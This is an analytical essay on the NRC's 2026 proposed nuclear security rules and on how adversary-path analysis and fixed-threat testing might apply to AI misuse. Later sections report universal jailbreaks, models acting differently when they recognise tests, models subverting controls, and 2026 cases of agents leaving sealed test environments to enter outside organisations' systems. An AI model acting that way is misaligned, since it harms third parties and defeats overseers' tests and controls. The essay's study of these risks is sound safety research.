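In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), chairman Ho Nieh argued that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would cut unnecessary burden without compromising security. The NRC estimates savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of it going to industry. The total also covers changes to drug testing and other matters, so owners would save less than this on physical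 protection alone.

The NRC's summary of its analysis does not quantify any change in risk. If a successful attack would cost $100 billion, savings of about $50 million a year would outweigh the added risk only if the changes raised the yearly chance of such an attack, across all US plants, by less than one in 2,000. The design basis threat does not include a likelihood of attack, so neither the NRC nor its critics can easily say whether the increase is below that threshold.

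The NRC justifies fewer drills and exercises by pointing to the mature training programmes and consistent performance of existing guard forces. However, those guards earned that record under the current requirements, so it is weak evidence of how they would perform with half the drills. The argument applies even less to new plants, which have no record, and the NRC has asked for comments on whether to limit the changes there.

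One part of the proposal would tighten security for uranium and plutonium of "moderate strategic significance," for which the current rules date from 1979. It would require prompt detection, measures to delay theft, and analysis of each site. After 2001 the NRC ordered extra protection at fuel facilities with other categories of material but never wrote equivalent measures for this one. New reactors may use fuel in this category, including uranium enriched close to the 20 percent limit for low-enriched fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed this provision in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) but opposed most of the others.

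Comments closed on July 27, and the rule does not appear to have been final by October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that the NRC called a different rule, on reusing government test data, its "first major change" to reactor regulations under the president's order. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes another final rule, on licensing hearings, published on November 3.

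### Police instead of guards

The proposal would let an owner rely on police or other armed responders from outside the site, but relying on them entirely would require the commissioners' prior approval.

On the invented path, a saboteur needs another 480 seconds, or 8 minutes, after setting off the outer door's alarm. If police took 30 minutes to arrive, the owner would have to add 22 minutes of delay beyond the door for that alarm to be of any use. A new plant with very thick walls might manage this, but most existing buildings would probably need expensive work.

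The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that police have other emergencies and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. The draft partly addresses this by requiring owners to delay attackers long enough for the police to arrive, to have a backup plan for when the police are unavailable, and to layer the response so that no single failure leaves the plant undefended. Owners would also have to offer the police periodic training and evaluate their performance. But the training and qualification rules for guards would not apply to police officers, and owners have no authority to make a busy police force send anyone to an exercise.

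### Would a meltdown still count as sabotage?

Current rules require plants to prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposal, plants would instead have to prevent radioactive releases that cause off-site doses above certain limits. The NRC already uses these limits to judge reactor sites and designs. The limit is 25 rem (250 millisieverts), both for a person at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area over any two hours and for a person at the outer edge of the surrounding low-population zone over the whole release.

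Lyman objects that, under the proposed dose limit, attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC considering it radiological sabotage. About half the core melted in that accident, but the containment building held. The highest dose at the site boundary was probably below 1 millisievert, less than 1/250 of the proposed limit.

The draft largely supports him. It redefines a target set as a combination whose loss would probably cause a release above the dose limits. In the invented plant with two pumps and a diesel generator, attackers who stopped the cooling would now also have to defeat the containment:

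excessive release = loss of cooling AND loss of containment

Guarding the containment would then satisfy the rule even if attackers could destroy the diesel generator and melt the core. The owner would have to show that the containment could withstand a melting core, since the heat and pressure might break it even if the attackers did not damage it.

Lyman's wording goes a little further than the proposed rule's text. The NRC does not propose to change its definition of radiological sabotage, and plants would still have to protect against "the design basis threat of radiological sabotage". Existing plants could also comply by continuing to prevent core damage, as the NRC expects them to do. They have good commercial reasons to, because a meltdown destroys a very expensive reactor. But the minimum required by the rule would no longer include preventing every meltdown.

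The NRC's reason for the change is that some new reactors have no conventional core, so "core damage" is a poor test for them. That would justify a dose limit for those designs, but it is a weaker reason to change the rule for existing reactors, which all have conventional cores. The NRC has also asked whether the change would help new plants, since another of its rules already offers them a flexible objective.

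### Achievable target sets

The proposal would also tell owners to look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if attackers within the design basis threat could destroy it, if staff could not prevent the excessive release once the attackers could no longer interfere, and if the damage would irreversibly lead to that release. How much protection a plant needs would depend on the result:

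| What the owner's analysis shows | What the plant must do |
|---|---|
| No achievable target set, even without help from operators, alarms or guards | Follow separate rules on matters such as cyber security, but no longer the main physical protection rule |
| No achievable target set, but only because operators, alarms or guards would act | Run a protection programme designed to make sure they can act |
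| At least one achievable target set | Run a full protection programme |

This answers Cohn and colleagues' complaint that fixed target sets ignore time. If the attackers were gone within the invented plant's four-hour margin, the diesel might no longer be an achievable target set.

The draft is unclear about how an owner could show this. Under the draft, owners identifying target sets must not assume that the guards succeed, although they may count the delay that guards cause. Yet staff can start repairs only once the attackers can no longer interfere, which will often mean that guards or police have defeated them. The NRC would need to explain how an owner can estimate when that will happen without assuming who wins.

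A mistake in the analysis would also matter more than it does now. If planners overlook a shared pipe today, guards may leave one room unguarded, but they still patrol the site. Under the proposal, the same omission could lead an owner to conclude that the plant has no achievable target sets and needs no armed guards.

### Radioactive material and untested alarms

In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed looser rules for the two most dangerous categories of radioactive material, used in hospitals, industry and research. Owners would give security refresher training, and coordinate with local police, at least every three years instead of every year. They would no longer have to check each week that category 2 material is still there. The NRC reasoned that workers handle many of these sources daily and would notice a loss, but this reasoning does not apply to sources that are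 stored and rarely handled.

The NRC would also end ten-year reinvestigations of people with unescorted access. It reported that no reinvestigation had led an owner to revoke anyone's access since the requirement began in 2013. This suggests the checks find little, but it does not show whether they missed people who should have lost access.

The proposal to end the requirement for a maintenance and testing programme is harder to defend. The NRC argues that owners must already be able to detect, assess and respond to theft, which requires working equipment. It adds that normal operations exercise the equipment, so staff would notice and repair faults. Normal operations do exercise a door alarm that staff switch off every morning, but not a sensor that reacts only to intruders or a backup battery that nobody uses until the power fails. At Y-12, nobody could say when a feature of one security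 device had stopped working.

Suppose a sensor has a 10 percent chance each year of failing without any visible sign. If technicians test it once a year and repair any fault, it will be out of order about 5 percent of the time. If nobody tests it, it has a 65 percent chance of failing within ten years.

The June proposal would keep the requirement for reactors to test security equipment at set intervals and after every repair. A power plant needs stronger protection than a hospital, which may justify the difference. But the argument that a duty to detect intruders makes separate testing unnecessary would apply equally to reactors, where the NRC did not accept it.

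BTI's *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security*, a comment on the April proposal, supports removing the testing programme where the underlying performance objectives remain. Its main concern is that the rule leaves emergency response to be arranged between each owner and the local police, who may lack radiation expertise.

It is less clear whether the April proposal has become final, because FedScoop's report concerned reactor rules. The NRC was still proposing changes to the same regulations in the summer. One of these changes would exempt large components and robust structures that contain such material at reactor sites, according to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026).

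### Weaker rules and less independent tests

When a regulator removes a fixed requirement, it depends more on tests to show that a site is still secure. The NRC is removing fixed requirements for reactors, but after 2028 it will hand its most realistic test, the live exercise, to the reactors' owners.

Suppose an owner decides that eight armed responders are enough, and the guards' chance of winning an exercise falls from 95 to 80 percent. An inspector could find the violation under the current rule by counting the responders, but under the proposed rule might have to wait until the guards lose an exercise. The NRC would observe three exercises in nine years, with a 49 percent chance of seeing at least one loss. If it ran two exercises at each inspection, as it did in 2025, the chance would be 74 percent. The owner would have an 87 percent chance of seeing a loss in its nine annual exercises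 over the same period, but it influences how hard those exercises are.

The problem is smaller where tests are quick to repeat. If an owner replaces floodlights with thermal cameras, testers can cross the fence 30 times in a few nights and see whether the operators notice them. That would be better evidence than a light meter reading. The number of armed responders can't be tested this way, because each exercise takes weeks to prepare and gives one result. The case for dropping the required lighting level is therefore much stronger than the case for dropping the minimum of ten responders.

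Performance-based rules also need experienced inspectors. For new plants, the NRC would review the proposed measures before approving the security plan. For existing plants that change their programmes under the new criteria, it would inspect the changes. Lyman reports that the NRC has cut resources for some routine security inspections by more than half and moved some of the work to resident inspectors without specialised security training. According to FedScoop, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people.

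The NRC could keep the minimum of ten guards as a default and let a plant owner go below it after passing tests designed by someone else. A new reactor with strong built-in protection could still qualify for a smaller guard force. An existing plant would have to pass the tests before cutting guards, so the NRC would not have to rely on a failed force-on-force exercise afterward to show that the cut was a mistake.

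## Can adversary paths and timelines be used for AI misuse?

Much like a saboteur crossing a fence, someone who uses an AI system to steal data from a company's network has to finish before the defenders stop them. The attack takes several steps, some of which may alert somebody, and the defenders need time to act. Engineers developed path analysis for buildings, but the arithmetic works for any attack of this kind.

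### A misuse attempt as a path

An analyst starts by listing the attacker's steps and the time and skill each one needs. Lacking the knowledge for a step can stop an attacker as effectively as a locked vault, but an AI system may remove that barrier by explaining the step or doing it for him.

The analyst then adds the points of detection. The company that runs the AI system may notice suspicious requests, and the target's security staff may notice an intruder. The response could be to close an account, warn the target or call the police. As with guards, the response time includes the time spent reviewing the alert.

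In this invented case, a thief needs 50 days to steal a company's data. Any detection happens at the start of a stage.

| Stage | Who might notice | Chance of detection | Duration | Time left at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the target | AI company | 0.2 | 10 days | 50 days |
| Rent servers | Hosting firm | 0.1 | 5 days | 40 days |
| Prepare the tools | AI company | 0.6 | 20 days | 35 days |
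| Get into the network | Target | 0.3 | 5 days | 15 days |
| Find and copy the data | Target | 0.5 | 10 days | 10 days |

Suppose the defenders need 12 days to review an alert, identify the target and block the attack. An alarm at any of the first four stages comes in time, but one at the fifth comes two days late. The probability that the thief gets past the first four stages unnoticed is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20, so P_I, the probability of at least one timely alarm, is 0.80.

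If AI halves the length of every stage, the thief has 7.5 days left when he starts to enter the network, so an alarm there comes too late and P_I falls to 0.71. If AI cuts every stage to a quarter, an alarm at the third stage leaves 8.75 days and is also too late. Only an alarm at the first stage still comes in time, with half a day to spare, and P_I falls to 0.20. The chance of noticing the thief at each stage is the same in all three cases.

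P_I falls in jumps as the thief gets faster:

| How much faster the thief works | P_I |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.25 times | 0.80 |
| 1.25 to 2.9 times | 0.71 |
| 2.9 to 3.3 times | 0.28 |
| 3.3 to 4.2 times | 0.20 |
| More than 4.2 times | 0 |

The largest drop comes when the thief works almost three times as fast, because detection at the best point then comes too late to count. A small improvement from one AI model to the next could therefore cause most of the loss of protection.

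P_I also depends on which stage AI speeds up. If AI cuts the preparation of tools from 20 days to 5, the thief saves 15 days but P_I stays at 0.80, because an alarm at that stage still leaves 20 days. If AI halves only the last two stages, he saves 7.5 days but P_I falls to 0.71. The defenders might use AI too, and if they cut their response from 12 days to 3, P_I returns to 0.80 even against a thief who works four times as fast.

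### Where attackers spend their effort

For a real attack, analysts would need evidence of how long each stage takes. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected such estimates in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They divided a cyberattack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious software or message), delivery, exploitation of a flaw, installation, command and control of the captured machines, and actions on objectives, such as copying data.

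The team studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real breaches from the security firm Mandiant. They used these to choose seven common types of attack, from phishing to the use of previously unknown software flaws. Ten security experts at Google then estimated how many days of work it would take to repeat each stage of 13 damaging past attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. The experts assumed a colleague of average skill would do the work without AI.

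Weaponization took 36 percent of the effort on average, reconnaissance 19 percent and installation 3 percent. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's total effort, which weaponization did in nine of the 13 attacks.

If AI eliminated the effort of weaponization, the average attack would take about a third less effort. This might not give the target any less time to respond, because attackers usually prepare their tools before they touch the target's network. Easier preparation would let attackers mount more attacks, or bring in people who previously lacked the resources to attack. If an AI company could spot the preparation and raise the alarm, as in the invented case, faster preparation would leave less time to respond.

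Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection and hiding who was responsible, with a 40 percent success rate, and worst at exploiting software flaws, with 6 percent. The team concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Newer models are much more capable, so the test scores are more out of date than the estimates of human effort. Neither includes the chance of detection at each stage or the defenders' response time, so an analyst could not calculate P_I from them.

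### From steps to expected losses

Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimated the chance that attackers succeed at each step instead of the time they need. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. They took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, and calculated

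expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The first two factors give the frequency of attacks, which a design basis threat leaves out. An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded, so small improvements at each step can raise the overall chance substantially. An attacker with a 90 percent chance at each of ten steps succeeds 35 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 95 percent, he succeeds 60 percent of the time.

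The team decided against mapping a typical network in detail, the way a site analyst maps a building, because data on particular networks are sparse and one network would not represent the rest.

They based their estimates for attacks without AI on incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, they asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task in Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

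The AI available in 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The apparent declines in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, may be partly due to the method, because the AI estimators often gave narrower ranges than the original data, which lowered the averages.

In the ransomware scenario that human experts also answered, the AI estimators' probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact figures for decisions.

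Some of the results are also out of date. The team's "state of the art" model solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. For Cybench, the results for a model that can solve every task are now probably the better guide.

The model does not represent time. It includes the target's chance of noticing and stopping an attack in the estimated success rate, so an analyst could not use it to estimate the effect of a faster response. It also leaves out new defences that companies might adopt against AI, and assumes that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Both choices raise the estimated losses.

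### Safeguards as added time

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways a developer can argue that misuse risk is low. The developer can show that its model lacks the ability to help an attacker, or that its safeguards prevent attackers from using that ability. Either argument can form a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe enough.

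*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the second argument for an imaginary developer. It considers a novice with less than $30,000 who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and uses the creation of a dangerous pathogen as the example. It models the whole attempt with one curve rather than dividing this biological pathway into stages. The curve shows how the chance of success grows with the time the novice spends. Safeguards stretch the curve because he has to spend extra time getting around them.

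To measure that extra time, the developer pays testers to get answers to a list of harmful requests and records how long they take. Testers who would have lost their accounts can carry on, but the developer adds the time a real user would need to open a new one. A separate team of testers measures that delay. The new curve then follows from

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time he needs to evade the safeguards for those r requests. The functions p_with and p_without give the chance of success after a given time, with and without safeguards. Suppose 90 answers at three a day would give a novice a 10 percent chance of success after 30 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, he needs 90 days to reach the same 10 percent.

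Many people would give up before then. The developer calculates the yearly risk by combining the curve with experts' estimates of how long novices would persist, how many would try and how much damage a success would do. The AI system's contribution is this figure minus the risk without the system.

Under this method, closing an account works more like a barrier than the arrival of guards. If the thief in the invented case loses his account during the third stage and needs four days to open another, his attempt takes 54 days instead of 50. To stop him, someone would also have to use the alarm to warn the target or identify the thief.

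The safety case also compares how quickly the developer can respond with how quickly the risk from all its users could become unacceptable. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a simple method that defeats the safeguards for any request. In their illustrative example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because each attempt to cause harm takes a long time. The developer had promised to fix such a problem or restrict access within one month, which left two months to spare. If a novice could cause the harm within days of getting the jailbreak, a one-month response would be far too slow. The team left that problem for future work.

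### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out a long attack by themselves. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", uses a simulated company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the test has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The model has to find machines, exploit flaws, steal passwords and move from one machine to another. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

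Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

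The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three. The 95 percent intervals for these success rates, about 0.31 to 0.83 and 0.11 to 0.61, overlap, so the newer version's higher score could be partly luck. However, it also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment, which no model had finished before.

In these tests, the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders or defensive tools, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. In a path analysis, the probability of detection would be zero at every step. The tests therefore measure how often a model can complete the attack when nobody interferes, and do not provide an estimate of P_I. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

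The published results also measure the attack in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, with a limit of 100 million per attempt, but an analyst would need to know how many hours the attack takes. If a security team needs eight hours to respond, an alarm in the first 12 hours would come in time against a human who takes 20 hours, but no alarm would come in time against a model that finishes in six.

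### Adding defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same simulated attacks with and without AI agents defending the network. The defenders fixed weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded while the attack was under way. In two scenarios, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker went from capturing every target to capturing none. In a company network, the attacker still got in, but progressed a third as fast and took control of 45 percent fewer machines. This delay could be valuable if human staff were on their way.

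A smaller defending model detected the attacker in the company network ten times faster than the larger one. But it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Nuclear analysts would describe this as a high P_I with a low P_N, because the defender noticed the attack early but could not stop it.

Some of the researchers work for companies whose products were part of the tests, so independent tests would be useful. The defenders also had help that a real security team might lack. In one setup, a single agent had full control of every machine on the network. Still, the results show that success against an undefended network can be a poor predictor of success against a defended one.

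### Where the analogy weakens

A nuclear site plans for one attack at a time, perhaps by several groups, but an AI company may face thousands of misuse attempts at once. If P_I is 0.80 for each of ten independent attempts, the defenders have an 89 percent chance of failing to interrupt at least one. Reviewers must also divide their time among the attempts. In the invented case, a four-day backlog would raise the response time to 16 days and lower P_I to 0.71. A 24-day backlog would lower P_I to 0.28.

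Large numbers of attackers can also help the defenders, because one failed attempt may expose a method that others are using. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer uses newly discovered jailbreaks to retrain its safeguards every day. A nuclear site rarely has so many attacks to learn from.

Attackers can also do some steps offline. If the thief prepares his tools with a model downloaded to his own computer, no AI company can see his requests. With no chance of detection at the third stage, P_I falls from 0.80 to 0.50. P_I stays at 0.50 even if the downloaded model is worse and the stage takes 40 days instead of 20, because the extra time adds no chance of detecting him. An analyst who looks for the weakest path would therefore report 0.50, however good the AI company's monitoring is.

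A cyber attacker still has to enter the target's network, where its owner may notice him. In a biological attack, more of the work might happen in private, and the first outsider to notice could be a doctor treating the victims.

An AI company also cannot take back an answer the way guards can recover stolen plutonium. Suppose the company can respond only by closing accounts, and the thief has every answer he needs by the end of the third stage. The company then has to act before that stage ends, and detection in the target's network does not help. If the response takes 12 days, P_I is 0.71 at normal speed, 0.28 if AI halves the time each stage takes, and zero if AI cuts it to a quarter. A target company that is warned may be able to fix the flaw or change its passwords, which makes the stolen knowledge less useful, but it would be much harder to make instructions for a pathogen useless.

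The most serious practical problem is that there is little evidence for the detection chances. A nuclear site can estimate them by having testers cross its fence 30 times and counting the misses, but an AI company can count only the accounts it has closed, not the misusers it never noticed. Murray and colleagues had similar trouble with cyberattacks, because attackers rarely reveal their failures and victims can report only the attacks they have detected. If every detection chance in the invented case were half the stated value, P_I would be 0.49 instead of 0.80.

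Planted tests could supply some of the missing figures. If an AI company's staff made 50 fake misuse attempts and its reviewers caught 30, the estimated chance of detection would be 0.6, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.46 to 0.72. AISI has run several models against a test copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection tools as the live version. Such a test could show which steps of an attack set off an alarm and how long staff take to act on it. The figures would apply only to the methods the testers used, and an attacker who found a method that was harder to detect would have a better chance of succeeding than the figures suggest.

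## Is testing against a fixed adversary a usable model for AI?

Planted misuse attempts are component tests, because each one measures the chance of detection at a single step. Nuclear regulators also test a whole defence at once. An AI developer that copied them would need a written description of the attacker, a test of all the defences together against that attacker, and a definition of failure fixed beforehand. It would also need independent testers, regular repeat tests, and somebody with the power to insist on repairs. Versions of most of these existed by late 2026, though mostly in separate places.

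### Attackers sorted by level

The nearest thing AI has to a design basis threat is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It covers attackers who want to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could use each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. It then defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

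Lisa Thiergart described three of the security levels in her talk *Security*. Level 1 can hold off amateurs at best, level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 is for a company that is a state's priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* assumes that level 5 attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public.

RAND's levels include attackers well beyond those the NRC thinks a private guard force can be expected to beat, so a company can see which attackers it is not ready for. But the NRC specifies which attacker a reactor must be able to stop, and RAND's levels set no such requirement for companies. A company could also adopt every measure recommended for a level without testing whether the measures work together.

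### 153 novices in the attacker's place

For misuse, planners often worry about a novice attacker, and researchers can test real novices in that role. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI systems and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The developers' safety filters were off, so the trial represented an attacker who had already bypassed them.

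Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI system.

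The trial improves on a force-on-force exercise in some ways. The team registered its main outcome before it began, and an independent statistician assigned people to groups. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before scoring them, so the scorers did not know whose work they were judging, whereas the controllers of a mock attack can see who is attacking. But the trial was not fully independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund it and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the funders had no authority over the design.

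The trial had no threshold for failure because nobody has agreed how much uplift is too much. If a regulator had ruled beforehand that AI must not more than double a novice's chance of success, the result would not have shown whether the model met that limit. The ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

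No one played the defender, either. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which a real novice would have to obtain himself, perhaps being noticed as he did. The trial therefore measured one part of an attack, as engineers do when they time how long it takes to get through a door.

### The case for writing the attacker down

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) makes a general case for starting from the adversary. Motivated attackers look for gaps in a developer's defences and target them, while a developer going through its own list of safeguards may miss those gaps. Security teams already use the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to imitate known attackers, and the same could be done for attacks on AI systems.

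A fixed attacker also makes results comparable. If two companies test their safeguards against the same novice, with the same budget and the same number of weeks, a regulator can tell which safeguards are better. If each company chooses its own novice, a company may do well only because it chose a weak one.

At present, AI companies often don't make claims precise enough for such a test to check. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation of one of the 2026 incidents described below, argued that companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) added that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A written description of the adversary could make claims about misuse much more precise. It would help less with claims about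 loss of control, because there the adversary is the model itself, and nobody can yet specify its goals or capabilities.

Setting the criterion beforehand does not settle every dispute either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that AI might speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A threshold is of limited use if people with access to the same private data cannot tell whether a model has crossed it.

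### An attacker who improves between tests

A design basis threat can stay unchanged for years because people do not get much faster at breaking through doors, but AI attackers do improve. If the data thief in the earlier timeline doubled his speed every year, P_I would drop to 0.28 after about 18 months, halfway through the NRC's three-year cycle. It would reach zero after about 25 months, almost a year before the next exercise.

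The biology trial shows how quickly results go out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

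One reply is to test when capability changes instead of on a fixed schedule. A developer could run short tests on every new model and repeat the full trial whenever a score passes a set point. Short tests are practical. METR (2026) used five tasks and had ten business days of access to the model for its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. But the short test must still distinguish one model from the next, because if every new model gets full marks, the score cannot show when to repeat the full trial. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

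Another reply is to test against a range of attackers. A defence that stops an amateur today but not a crime syndicate may soon face amateurs with a syndicate's capabilities. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to empower attackers with few resources in this way. RAND's levels suit this change better than a single fixed threat does, because the definition of level 3 stays the same as more people meet it. An owner who knows the result at several levels can anticipate the problem.

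### No single target

A reactor has a list of target sets, and an attacker who reaches none of them has failed. Among the uses of a fixed adversary in AI, the nuclear model probably fits weight theft best, because a developer can list where copies of the weights are and testers can try to reach one.

Testing against a fixed adversary works less well for the know-how behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the security levels to research discoveries and lists 44 ways an attacker might obtain them. These discoveries exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can be learned from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so guards cannot protect them all.

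A model in public use has no such perimeter. Someone may use it to write malicious software, plan a biological attack or do something nobody has thought of, and the harm occurs far from the developer's premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory outside tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Testing each area against three levels of attacker would already take 12 tests. If each took eight weeks, like the biology trial, running them one after another would take almost two years.

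Planners could shorten the list the way vital area analysts do, by starting from the consequences they most need to prevent and working backwards. This is an inference from nuclear practice, where analysts can miss a shared pipe even with complete drawings of the reactor. AI planners could likewise miss ways of causing those consequences, especially since nobody has a complete account of what a general-purpose model can be used for.

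### When the stated threat becomes a ceiling

A company that knows which attacker a test will use has little reason to prepare for a better one. Suppose its safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts by the novice in the test description, but only 40 percent of attempts by someone slightly more skilled. If one attempt in ten comes from a more skilled attacker, those attackers account for 57 percent of the successful attacks, none of which would appear in a test that uses only the novice.

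AI developers can also prepare more thoroughly than guards, because they can train a model on the test itself. Cotra wrote that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game the published alignment tests.

The nuclear industry's remedies would partly work for AI. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret, and DOE sometimes tests beyond its design basis threat. AI evaluators could likewise withhold the details of a test and report how strong an attacker must be before the defence fails, instead of only whether it passed. Cotra would rather have evaluators form hypotheses about what might go wrong, look for evidence in whatever way seems promising, and publish as much of it as they can. That suits a young science better than a fixed exercise does, but two such investigations may examine different things, so comparing them is a poor way to tell whether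 a company has improved. A company would be wise to have both fixed tests and open-ended investigations.

### Does the model know it is a test?

Guards know about an exercise because the site has to tell them, while a model may work out from the task that it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) refers to Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which demonstrated that models behave differently depending on how aware they are of evaluation and oversight.

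In a hypothetical case, a model behaves badly in 10 percent of real tasks but in only 1 percent of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will behave badly in 1.9 percent of tests, less than a fifth of the true rate. Running more tests would make that figure more precise without correcting the error. Bad behaviour in a test that the model has recognised is strong evidence of a problem, as is a loss by guards who had weeks of warning, but good behaviour in such a test is weak evidence of safety.

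The biology trial had a milder version of the same problem. Its participants knew whether they had access to AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

Surprise tests are easier to arrange in AI than at a reactor, where guards might shoot an unannounced tester. A developer can mix planted requests with ordinary ones, so that neither the model nor the staff who review alerts can easily pick them out. The staff and the monitoring software are worth testing too. METR's *Featured Research* lists a mock attack, published in March 2026, on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents.

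Evaluators can also study what a model does when nobody is testing it. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether models try to subvert their controls during use by OpenAI's own staff. It will also examine whether monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind such an attempt. That matters because records of ordinary use reveal misbehaviour only if someone can recognise it.

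### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI agents being tested got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had left test environments that were supposed to be sealed and entered outside organisations' systems. METR investigated the first case with Redwood Research and has begun investigating the second. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its own evaluations.

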